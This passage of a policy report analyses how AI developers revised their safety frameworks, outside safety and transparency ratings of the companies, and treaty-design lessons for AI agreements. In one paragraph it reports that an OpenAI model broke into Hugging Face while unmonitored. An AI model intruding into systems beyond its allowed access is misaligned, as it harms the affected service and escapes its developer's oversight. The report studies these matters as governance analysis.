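Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict test, they made 70 percent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions and is widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, one of the revisions that leaned most towards strengthening. The company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Under the lenient test, the overall gap almost closes, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings counted as silent. Developers therefore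 usually mentioned the part of the framework they had weakened, but often didn't say that it was weaker. For instance, Google DeepMind's announcement described its danger thresholds as "sharpened", although the company had removed the figure from one of them.

None of this shows that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may care most about what is new. But a reader who relies on changelogs will still get too favourable a view of the changes.

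Longer explanations did not solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet 67 percent of the changes were still unannounced under the strict test. Redlines work better. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026, it wrote that neither of its two main updates significantly changed the substance. Zhu traced that revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. The redline showed all five, though a reader would still have had to work out which edits mattered.

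Some edits come without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file with another under the same label. The old file, like the Seoul commitments, covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The new file omitted "match or", so it no longer covered a model that only equalled its best rivals.

### Learning or loosening

A weaker promise can be an improvement if the original was badly designed. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had once finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It wrote that the delay had allowed better tests, and extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict a safety margin that the old policy had assumed. Correcting the promise about the margin made sense because Anthropic could not keep it. Extending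 the interval to six months is harder to justify, since a one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 divided its critics in a similar way, and their reviews suggest that a revision can be better thought out yet bind the company less. The company dropped the two lowest of its four risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects that these levels had helped people compare how dangerous different models were, though it also sets out the case that they had no practical function, because any model was at least "low" and everyone accepted the release of "medium" ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better but underspecified". It praised the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but complained that the document was not much of a commitment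 because it did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

Other changes had little to do with experience. Microsoft extended the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, and said it did so to align with regulatory obligations.

Only a quarter of the changes to existing commitments made them stricter. If developers were only correcting mistakes, they should have found many early promises too lenient, particularly as models became more dangerous. Some of the imbalance could still come from correcting mistakes, because companies wrote their first frameworks for capabilities that did not exist yet and may have promised more than was workable. The additions may also be corrections that filled gaps in the first drafts. Such corrections probably explain much of the record, but not the deletion of figures, which made the frameworks harder to check without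 making them more accurate.

### Text and practice since September 2026

Neither study looked at what the companies did in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, although xAI's framework committed the company to share evaluation results.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's safety practice ran ahead of its written rules. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning on its more capable models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying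 activity. It described its newer practices in separate publications, most recently *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, which covers the stages from sandboxed research to public release. A count based on the April 2025 framework would miss these newer practices.

Removing a safety goal can be harmless when the developer has already met it. Anthropic's safety roadmap had included building an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

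The company went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy no longer required a pause, because version 3.0 had dropped that promise nine months earlier. Version 3.1 had then made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit.

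The pause is good evidence that deleting a promise does not always change a company's conduct, but weaker evidence that the deletion did not matter. The old promise also covered training, and it stated a condition that outsiders could use to judge a decision to resume. Anthropic can end a voluntary pause on whatever grounds it chooses. It may yet set written rules for some of these decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on how fast AI development should proceed.

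## What repeated outside ratings show

Zhu's counts cover what companies write. Outside raters also try to judge what companies do, and some have rated them often enough to compare scores across years. If the pledges were deepening in practice, companies' scores on a constant scale should rise.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has graded leading AI companies four times since December 2024. Its grades rose during 2025 and fell in 2026. Much of the fall comes from two companies, and changes in how the institute graded could account for some of the rest.

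### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute first chooses indicators, the points on which it compares companies. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. One risk-assessment indicator is whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its release.

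For the 2026 edition, staff then collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June. They also sent nine companies 35 questions about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside evaluators. They sorted everything into grading sheets for a panel of seven experts, mostly academics. Each reviewer graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their expertise. Reviewers worked from written grading standards but could give each indicator whatever weight they chose.

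An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4, a B as 3 and so on down to 0 for an F, with pluses and minuses in between. A company's overall score is

*S* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₄ + *m*₅ + *m*₆) / 6,

where each *m* is the average of the reviewers' grades in one domain. The four indicators on safety frameworks therefore count as much together as the ten on information sharing. One of those ten records whether a company follows the Seoul commitments and another whether it answered the institute's survey, so a company can gain a little by filling in a questionnaire.

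### Four editions of grades

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
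| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Mean of the six companies in all editions | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Mean of the eight companies in the last two | – | – | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The Seoul pledge probably contributed to the early rise. All six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had signed it, but Meta, xAI and Zhipu had not yet published a safety framework and got an F in that domain. By the summer edition, after the Seoul deadline, Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, and both had moved up to a D+. Zhipu still hadn't published one and still had an F. The rest of the rise is hard to interpret because the institute had also cut its indicators from 42 to 33 and changed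 part of its panel.

xAI and DeepSeek account for about four fifths of the fall in the average score from 1.56 to 1.39. The average for the other six companies went from 1.71 to 1.67. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's scores barely changed, and Meta's improved. OpenAI's letter grade dropped from C+ to C only because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3.

DeepSeek's record suggests that grades at the bottom of the table are unreliable. The company scored 0.37, 1.02 and then 0.47 within a year, and answered none of the surveys. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. When a company publishes very little, its score depends heavily on how each reviewer treats missing evidence.

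The decline at xAI is more likely to be real. The company answered every earlier survey but not the 2026 one. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

### Why the fall is not a clean trend

New indicators do not explain the fall in 2026. The institute kept all 35 from the previous edition and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where the eight companies' average grade rose slightly. The average also rose slightly in safety frameworks and existential safety, but it fell in risk assessment (from about 1.7 to 1.1), governance (1.5 to 1.1) and information sharing (2.0 to 1.7). These averages are rough because they are calculated from letter grades, and an F can stand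 for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

A change to the survey may have mattered more. In 2026 the institute asked companies to describe their financial and other ties to each outside evaluator. The panel then noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. Reviewers who learn more about an arrangement may grade it lower even if the company hasn't changed it.

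The panel also changed. Two of the eight reviewers from the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) left, and one new reviewer joined. Even small differences in strictness can change a company's score. If four people grade a domain and one of them gives a company a B− where a predecessor would have given a B, the company's overall score falls by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.01, which is as much as Anthropic lost. Google DeepMind's loss of 0.07 would take about six such differences.

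The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't correct for this. But four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on every panel. If they graded the same domains each time, the institute could produce a more consistent series by publishing the average of only their grades.

The hardest problem is that the companies' models became much more capable between editions, and reviewers can interpret the same absolute standards differently. A reviewer who asks whether a company tests its models for hacking ability will give the same tests the same grade every year. A reviewer who asks whether those tests are good enough for the current model will give them a lower grade as models become more dangerous. A lower grade from the first reviewer would be a sign of dilution, but one from the second could also reflect ossification. The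 panel's conclusion that companies "have not kept pace" suggests that at least some reviewers judged the tests against current models, but the averages combine both kinds of grades.

Some of the written findings are easier to interpret than the scores. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Anthropic with running the only trials that measured biological risk with human participants. A year later, no company had run a trial of how much its flagship model, the one the panel assessed, helps people cause harm, so practice had worsened, at least for those models.

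The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B−, because reviewers liked its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review. In an average grade, as in a count of commitments, extra detail can offset the loss of the strongest promise.

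The latest edition covers evidence through June 2026, so its grades do not reflect OpenAI's additional monitoring from August or Anthropic's pause in November.

### Ratings that use other methods

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to judgement than the AI Safety Index. Academic researchers score each company's disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reveals how much computing power it used to train its flagship model. Two people score every answer separately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 answers before discussing the rest. No one can calculate a similar figure for the AI Safety Index while its individual grades stay confidential.

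The average transparency score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The method also changed both times. In 2024 the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, instead of relying on information that was already public. Companies responded by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which produced much of the rise.

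For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 came from splitting, merging or rewriting old ones, often to make them stricter. For example, a company had previously earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The drop of 17 points is therefore even weaker evidence of a trend than the fall in the AI Safety Index.

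But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic's fell by five and Amazon's by two. Stricter indicators alone cannot explain why some scores fell so much more than others, because they applied to all of these companies.

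SaferAI, the group behind Stelling and colleagues' study, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in the 2025 study, as they do in the framework grades of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute's own panel assigns those grades using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two ratings are not independent, and their agreement shows that two sets of judges read similar material in a similar way.

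xAI and Mistral score near the bottom of both the safety and transparency indexes. Meta's safety grade rose in every edition, while its transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025. These results can both be right, since Meta published a safety framework but disclosed less about how it built its models. Average scores on both indexes rose and then fell, but at different times. The average safety grade was still rising in 2025, when the average transparency score had already fallen from the year before, so the similar pattern is not evidence of a common cause.

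### Objections to the safety index

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which is more a policy position than a safety practice.

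If reviewers gave equal weight to the ten indicators in that domain, this one would determine less than 2 percent of the overall score. The institute also publishes the evidence it gives the panel, so readers can check the facts and disagree with the grades. A strict panel would lower grades in every edition, but it would cause a downward trend only if it became stricter. The institute's views are therefore a better reason to doubt that a company deserves an F than to doubt that xAI got worse.

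Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral's customers decide how to deploy these models and can add their own safety controls. Mistral also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the few companies that would otherwise decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The complaint has some basis. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. For this reason, reviewers in the first edition criticised Meta for releasing its weights. But openness does not explain all of Mistral's score. Alibaba Cloud, which had also released the weights of its flagship model, scored 0.87 to Mistral's 0.33. Mistral got an F for risk assessment, which a developer can do before releasing anything. It also finished in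 the bottom three of the 2025 transparency index, which gives credit for open weights, with a closed flagship model.

Chinese companies might have a fairer complaint. Companies earn points on the index for voluntary policies and public documents, while developers in China must follow binding rules on matters such as security assessments before release. The institute acknowledged this in 2025 and now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain. That helps them interpret the evidence, but a company that relies on the law and publishes little will still score badly on information sharing.

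### Whether ratings change what companies do

Research on older ratings gives some reason to expect that ratings influence companies' conduct. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred American companies and the environmental ratings that the agency KLD produced for investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies got their first rating for reasons unrelated to their recent conduct. Companies with poor ratings later improved their record on toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was stronger in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

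The AI Safety Index does not show the same pattern. Between the first and latest editions, the three companies that started with the highest scores gained an average of 0.65 points. The three that started lowest gained an average of 0.11, and Meta was the only one of them to improve. The index also lacks a good comparison group because the institute rates nearly all the leading developers, whereas Chatterji and Toffel could compare rated companies with unrated ones.

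The transparency index fits their result better. AI21 Labs rose from 25, one of the lowest scores in 2023, to 66 in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Some reshuffling was likely anyway, because unusually high or low scores often move back towards the average and the researchers had replaced most of their indicators. The two indexes may also differ because a company can often gain a transparency point by publishing a fact it already knows, whereas xAI would have to hire people to build a serious safety team.

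The institute's recommendations allow a more direct test. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By the winter edition Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version, and by June 2026 it had published one. The index may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic also had to consider California's new AI law, which protects whistleblowers. In July 2025 the institute also told Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul. A year later Zhipu had not published it, although it answered the survey every time.

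Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that growing participation "shows that they care". In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), Ben Cumming of the institute called the five replies in the winter of 2025 a win for transparency. Participation rose from two companies to three and then to five, but it stayed at five in 2026, when Meta answered for the first time and xAI dropped out.

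Replying to the survey also improves a company's score. In the first edition, the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company did not engage with the survey. Engagement has since been a separate indicator. A company can therefore fill in the survey to protect its grade without changing anything else.

By contrast, participation in the transparency index fell. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Anthropic submitted no report in 2025 but answered the Future of Life Institute's survey a few months later, perhaps partly because the survey is much shorter.

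Wan and colleagues noticed that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of their 2025 table. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, ratings can push the worst performers towards the industry average, but companies that have reached it will have little reason to go further.

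## Starting with many members or with a committed few

At the Seoul summit, two governments signed up sixteen organisations to a pledge that left each organisation to set its own danger thresholds. The governments could instead have agreed on a demanding pledge with two or three willing companies and admitted others later. Economists and political scientists have debated since the 1990s which order works better, mostly for agreements on climate, ozone and trade.

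### Broad, then deep

In *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions*, Schmalensee (1996) argued for starting with many members. Governments were then negotiating limits on carbon dioxide for the industrialised countries alone, an approach the paper calls "deep, then broad". Schmalensee doubted that they could add other countries later. Strict limits in some countries would push carbon-intensive investment into others, and the owners of those investments would then oppose their host countries joining. If the first members traded emission permits, any change to the rules would cost some permit holders money, and they would resist it.

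Under the "broad, then deep" alternative, nearly every country would join on terms that were not burdensome on average, and members would spend the early years building institutions. Countries would negotiate emission targets but show compliance in advance, by demonstrating that their policies were likely to meet those targets. Schmalensee preferred this approach because governments control their policies better than their emissions in a given year. An expert body would forecast each country's emissions, ideally about as accurately as the OECD forecasts inflation, so that the public could judge which countries were keeping up. Members could collectively decide to tighten the targets later.

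The argument relies on delay doing little harm. Climate damage depends mainly on emissions that accumulate over many decades, so weak commitments in the first decade add little to it, and later cuts may cost less because technology will have improved. AI developers have much less time. Seventeen months before OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest danger level, that level was still hypothetical.

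The argument also relies on members using the early years to build institutions. Without its forecasting body, Schmalensee's plan would only give countries undemanding targets. The Seoul summit brought in members but did not create a body to review their frameworks, and neither did the Paris summit nine months later.

The ozone treaties are probably the best-known success for the broad-first order. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but accepted no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and later revisions turned the limits into a phase-out. The protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. Together they accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption, according to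 Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

It is hard to know how much credit the shallow Vienna Convention deserves for the Montreal Protocol. Scientists reported the ozone hole within weeks of the Vienna signing, and the finding refuted models that had made the problem look less serious. Replacing CFCs was also cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* draws a different lesson from Montreal, that negotiators should enlist industry's expertise and choose manageable goals. The protocol also had two provisions that no AI pledge has. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered and bind every member to them.

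Climate negotiators began the same way but had less success. Governments, including the United States, adopted a framework convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and bound only industrialised countries to cut emissions. *Practical Climate Change Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty without meaningful participation by major developing countries. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification, and President Bush repudiated it in 2001. The broad first agreement therefore did not secure a deeper second one. The Paris agreement of 2015 returned to near-universal membership and let each country write its own pledge.

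### Deep, then broad

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose treaty model appeared at the start, made the opposite case in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They noticed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for. They argued that this can be a rational choice, because large agreements that began small tend to end up deeper than those that began large.

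Their model orders states by how much cooperation each prefers. Members vote on a single level of cooperation for all of them, and changing it takes two-thirds of the votes. The founders are the states that want the most cooperation, and they admit others only as those states become willing to accept more.

Suppose five companies are considering a common minimum of extra safety testing for each new model. Company A wants 10 weeks, B wants 8, C wants 6, D wants 4 and E wants 2. Each likes a requirement less the further it is from its own figure. They start with no requirement and vote on changes one week at a time.

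If all five join at once and decide by consensus, E blocks a third week and the requirement stops at two. With a two-thirds rule, a change needs four of the five votes. A, B, C and D all support a fourth week, but only A, B and C support a fifth, so the requirement stops at four. Under a simple majority rule, those three votes are enough, and the requirement reaches six.

If A and B instead start alone, they settle on eight weeks, because B will accept no more. C joins and would prefer six but has only one vote in three. When D joins, the members who want less have two votes in four. When E joins, they have three in five, which is enough to cut the requirement to six under simple majority. The requirement stays at eight under the stricter rules, because three in five is less than two-thirds.

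| Votes needed to change the requirement | All five join at once | Companies join one at a time, starting with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Two-thirds | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| More than half | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

The same five companies with the same preferences can therefore end up with a requirement two or four times as high, depending on the order in which they join. Rules that make change difficult keep a broad agreement shallow, but they also stop later members from weakening a deep one. Under simple majority, the order makes no difference once all five have joined.

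The table assumes that D and E are willing to join at eight weeks. But E's ideal is two weeks, so it would rather have no agreement than an eight-week requirement, and D is indifferent between the two. The club would then stop at three or four members, so the founders have to wait for the others' preferences to change. If experience with testing raised D's and E's preferred requirement to five weeks, both would prefer eight weeks to no agreement and would join. They would still vote with C to lower the requirement, but would be one vote short. If all five had joined at once with these new preferences, the requirement would have stopped at five weeks under a two-thirds rule.

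While a small club waits to expand, D and E do no extra testing. If its three members each do eight extra weeks, that adds up to 24 weeks per round of models, compared with 20 if all five companies do four. The small club does more testing in total, but this comparison treats a week at A, which is already careful, as equal to a week at E. If E is the company most likely to release something dangerous, four weeks at E may be worth more than all the additional testing at A, B and C.

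The history of the European Union fits the argument quite well. Six states founded its forerunner, the European Community, partly because others were unwilling to integrate their economies as closely, and cooperation deepened as more countries joined. But agreements that start small usually start with the keenest states, which might have gone as far under another admission rule. Gilligan also points to other explanations for Europe's progress. More members can contribute more to a shared good, and in some areas the EU stopped requiring identical national rules and let members recognise each other's.

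### When members can have different terms

Gilligan argued that the supposed conflict between breadth and depth comes mostly from assuming that every member must accept the same level of commitment. For example, three countries might share a polluted lake, with two keen to clean it and one reluctant. The two keen countries can agree on low limits for themselves and offer the third a looser limit that is still below its current emissions. Loosening their own limits would not attract the third country, which wants freedom for itself but would prefer its neighbours to be clean.

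Gilligan's model replaces voting with bargaining. Each state *i* has a preferred level of its own pollution, *z*ᵢ, and would like everyone else's to be zero. If *x*ᵢ is what it actually emits, its welfare is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²,

where the sum covers all the other states. Without a treaty, each state emits its preferred amount. One state then proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. Every invited state has to get enough from the deal to sign it, and enough to keep to it when the penalty for cheating is that the others go back to polluting for a time.

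In the numerical example, four states prefer to emit one unit each, a fifth prefers two, and State 1 makes the proposal. The limits below depend on whether the treaty includes the reluctant fifth state.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

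Including the reluctant state makes the treaty deeper for most of the others. State 5's cut makes states 2, 3 and 4 better off, so they will accept tighter limits in return. State 1 gives up slightly less than before, which is its reward for making the proposal.

State 5 would do slightly better outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. It joins only because the model requires every invited state to agree, so if it refused, there would be no treaty until the next round of bargaining. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Real treaties take effect without some of the states they concern, and a voluntary pledge among companies doesn't need every developer to sign.

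Members of an agreement sometimes have to accept identical terms. Countries that share a currency, for example, have to share one money supply, and European governments discussed letting a "hard core" adopt the euro first. Most of the AI promises, however, can differ between companies. A developer can test its models for longer than its rivals without making their tests less useful. Common terms matter more when companies have to use one another's information, as with a shared format for reporting incidents.

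### How the trade system changed as it grew

Gilligan compares agreements when they are created, but an agreement can still lose depth later as it adds members. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, looked for such a loss in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. They measured depth by how much more two countries import from each other when both are members. Their estimates use trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012 and control for anything constant about each pair and anything that affected a country's overall trade in a particular year.

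When GATT had ten members, joint membership was associated with about 20 percent more imports. By the mid-1960s, when it had around 60 members, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was larger at the start of the WTO, about 48 percent with 98 members, but it too was statistically undetectable by 2005, when the WTO had about 148 members.

The result is weaker for GATT than for the WTO. When Bearce and colleagues used a stricter method that also counts pairs of countries with little or no trade, GATT showed no positive effect at any size, so there was no benefit that could shrink as it grew. The WTO's effect still declined with each new member. Size may not be the only cause of the decline. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so the founders had easy cuts to make, and the cuts left for later rounds were harder.

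Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let any member block a new agreement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. Governments that had promised to lower tariffs protected their industries in other ways, which the members could not agree to forbid.

The trade system's formal commitments deepened for decades. Bown and Staiger record that eight rounds of negotiations brought average tariffs on industrial goods below 4 percent while membership grew from 23 to 161. The last of those rounds created the WTO, with stronger rules on disputes, and concluding it required the combined power of the United States and the European Community. The next round ended without a deal after 14 years. A broad agreement can therefore deepen when powerful members insist, but the trade record also shows a gap in the five-company example, where a strict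 voting rule protected eight weeks of testing from members who wanted less. That rule would not stop a reluctant member from assigning two junior staff to the tests and taking eight weeks over them.

### What Seoul and the industry's clubs are missing

Gilligan's reasoning implies that Seoul's breadth did not have to make it shallow. Each company wrote its own thresholds, so reluctant signatories did not force Anthropic or Google to accept weaker ones. But in Gilligan's model, the states bargain over their separate terms. State 5 cuts its pollution from 2 units to 1.34 because the others cut theirs in exchange and would stop if it cheated. Nobody at Seoul negotiated over a company's thresholds, and no company offered to tighten its own if another did the same. A signatory could choose thresholds it never expected to reach. In the lake example, this would be like letting state 5 announce a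 limit of 2 units, the amount it already emits.

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the 1998 model, since its six signatories accepted the same four steps. Each could refuse, so the accord could require no more than the least willing of them would accept, just as E holds the requirement at two weeks under consensus. Having only six signatories did not help much, because they included Meta and xAI as well as higher-rated developers.

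The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI developers, selects its members. In mid-2025 it had six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A candidate must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company can qualify while some months behind the leaders.

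Under the safety criteria in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose serious risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also have a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

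The Forum's admission test checks that a company has certain processes but sets no minimum standard for them. A company that reviews each model for a day could pass, and so could one that spends ten weeks, so in terms of the five-company example, members have no agreed number of weeks to defend. The criteria also contain no rule against lowering a standard after joining, and they do not mention expulsion. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but this would not have disqualified it, because its reviews could still lead it to hold back a model.

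An admission test also has little force unless outsiders want to join. Trade agreements can offer lower tariffs to members alone, but the main benefit of AI safety, a smaller chance of catastrophe, reaches everyone, including developers who did nothing for it. The Forum does offer its members information that outsiders might well want. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists attackers, their methods and dangerous model capabilities among the subjects covered. But withholding warnings to make membership more attractive would leave outsiders' models easier to attack, and the Forum says it wants its sharing to support collaboration with the wider field.

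A smaller group may soon try something closer to the 1998 design. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The three developers have the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, so the founders would be a committed few, at least by the industry's standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

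Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The planned AI body would have no government oversight, although the three companies had first wanted it. Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. When the plan became public, the companies had not said what powers the body would have to enforce its standards. Expulsion from FINRA can put a broker out of business. If a developer can lawfully release models without joining the AI body, an expelled developer will lose some reputation and perhaps some customers.

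The founders could write a no-backsliding rule without government help. They might let a simple majority raise a testing standard but require every member's consent to lower it. Under that rule, the standard in the five-company example would reach six weeks if all the companies joined at once, and would stay at eight if A and B had started the club. No AI pledge so far has such a rule.

Companies would have reasons to object to such a rule. It would keep mistakes in place as well as good safeguards, and early frameworks contained several promises that turned out to be impractical. A founder that needs its rivals' permission to reverse a commitment may also agree to less at the start. If B feared it would one day need to cut its testing to six weeks, it might refuse to go above six, and the club would lose the two weeks the rule was supposed to protect. Letting a standard lapse after a fixed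 period unless members renew it would reduce that fear, but it would also give C, D and E a regular chance to bargain the standard down.

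## The Paris climate model of repeated pledging and review

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, which nearly every country joined, each country writes its own pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions and must submit a new one every five years. The five-company example instead assumed one requirement for everybody and a vote to change it. The Paris negotiators accepted shallow first pledges on the theory that repetition would deepen them.

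### What the cycle requires

A round begins when a country submits its "nationally determined contribution", a plan for limiting its emissions. It then reports its emissions and its progress in a common format every two years. According to *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), technical experts then examine whether the country has achieved its contribution and where it could improve, and the country discusses its progress with the other members. All the members also periodically take stock of how far their combined efforts go towards the temperature goal. The first of these global stocktakes ended in 2023, in time to inform the pledges due in early 2025.

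The Paris Agreement's binding rules mostly cover procedure rather than what countries pledge or achieve. Countries are legally required to submit a pledge every five years, report on it and undergo review. They must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge, but they break no rule if those measures fall short. Under the agreement, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last one, whereas the clauses that create duties use "shall". The agreement doesn't define progression. Its compliance committee isn't allowed to punish countries, and a country can leave with a year's notice.

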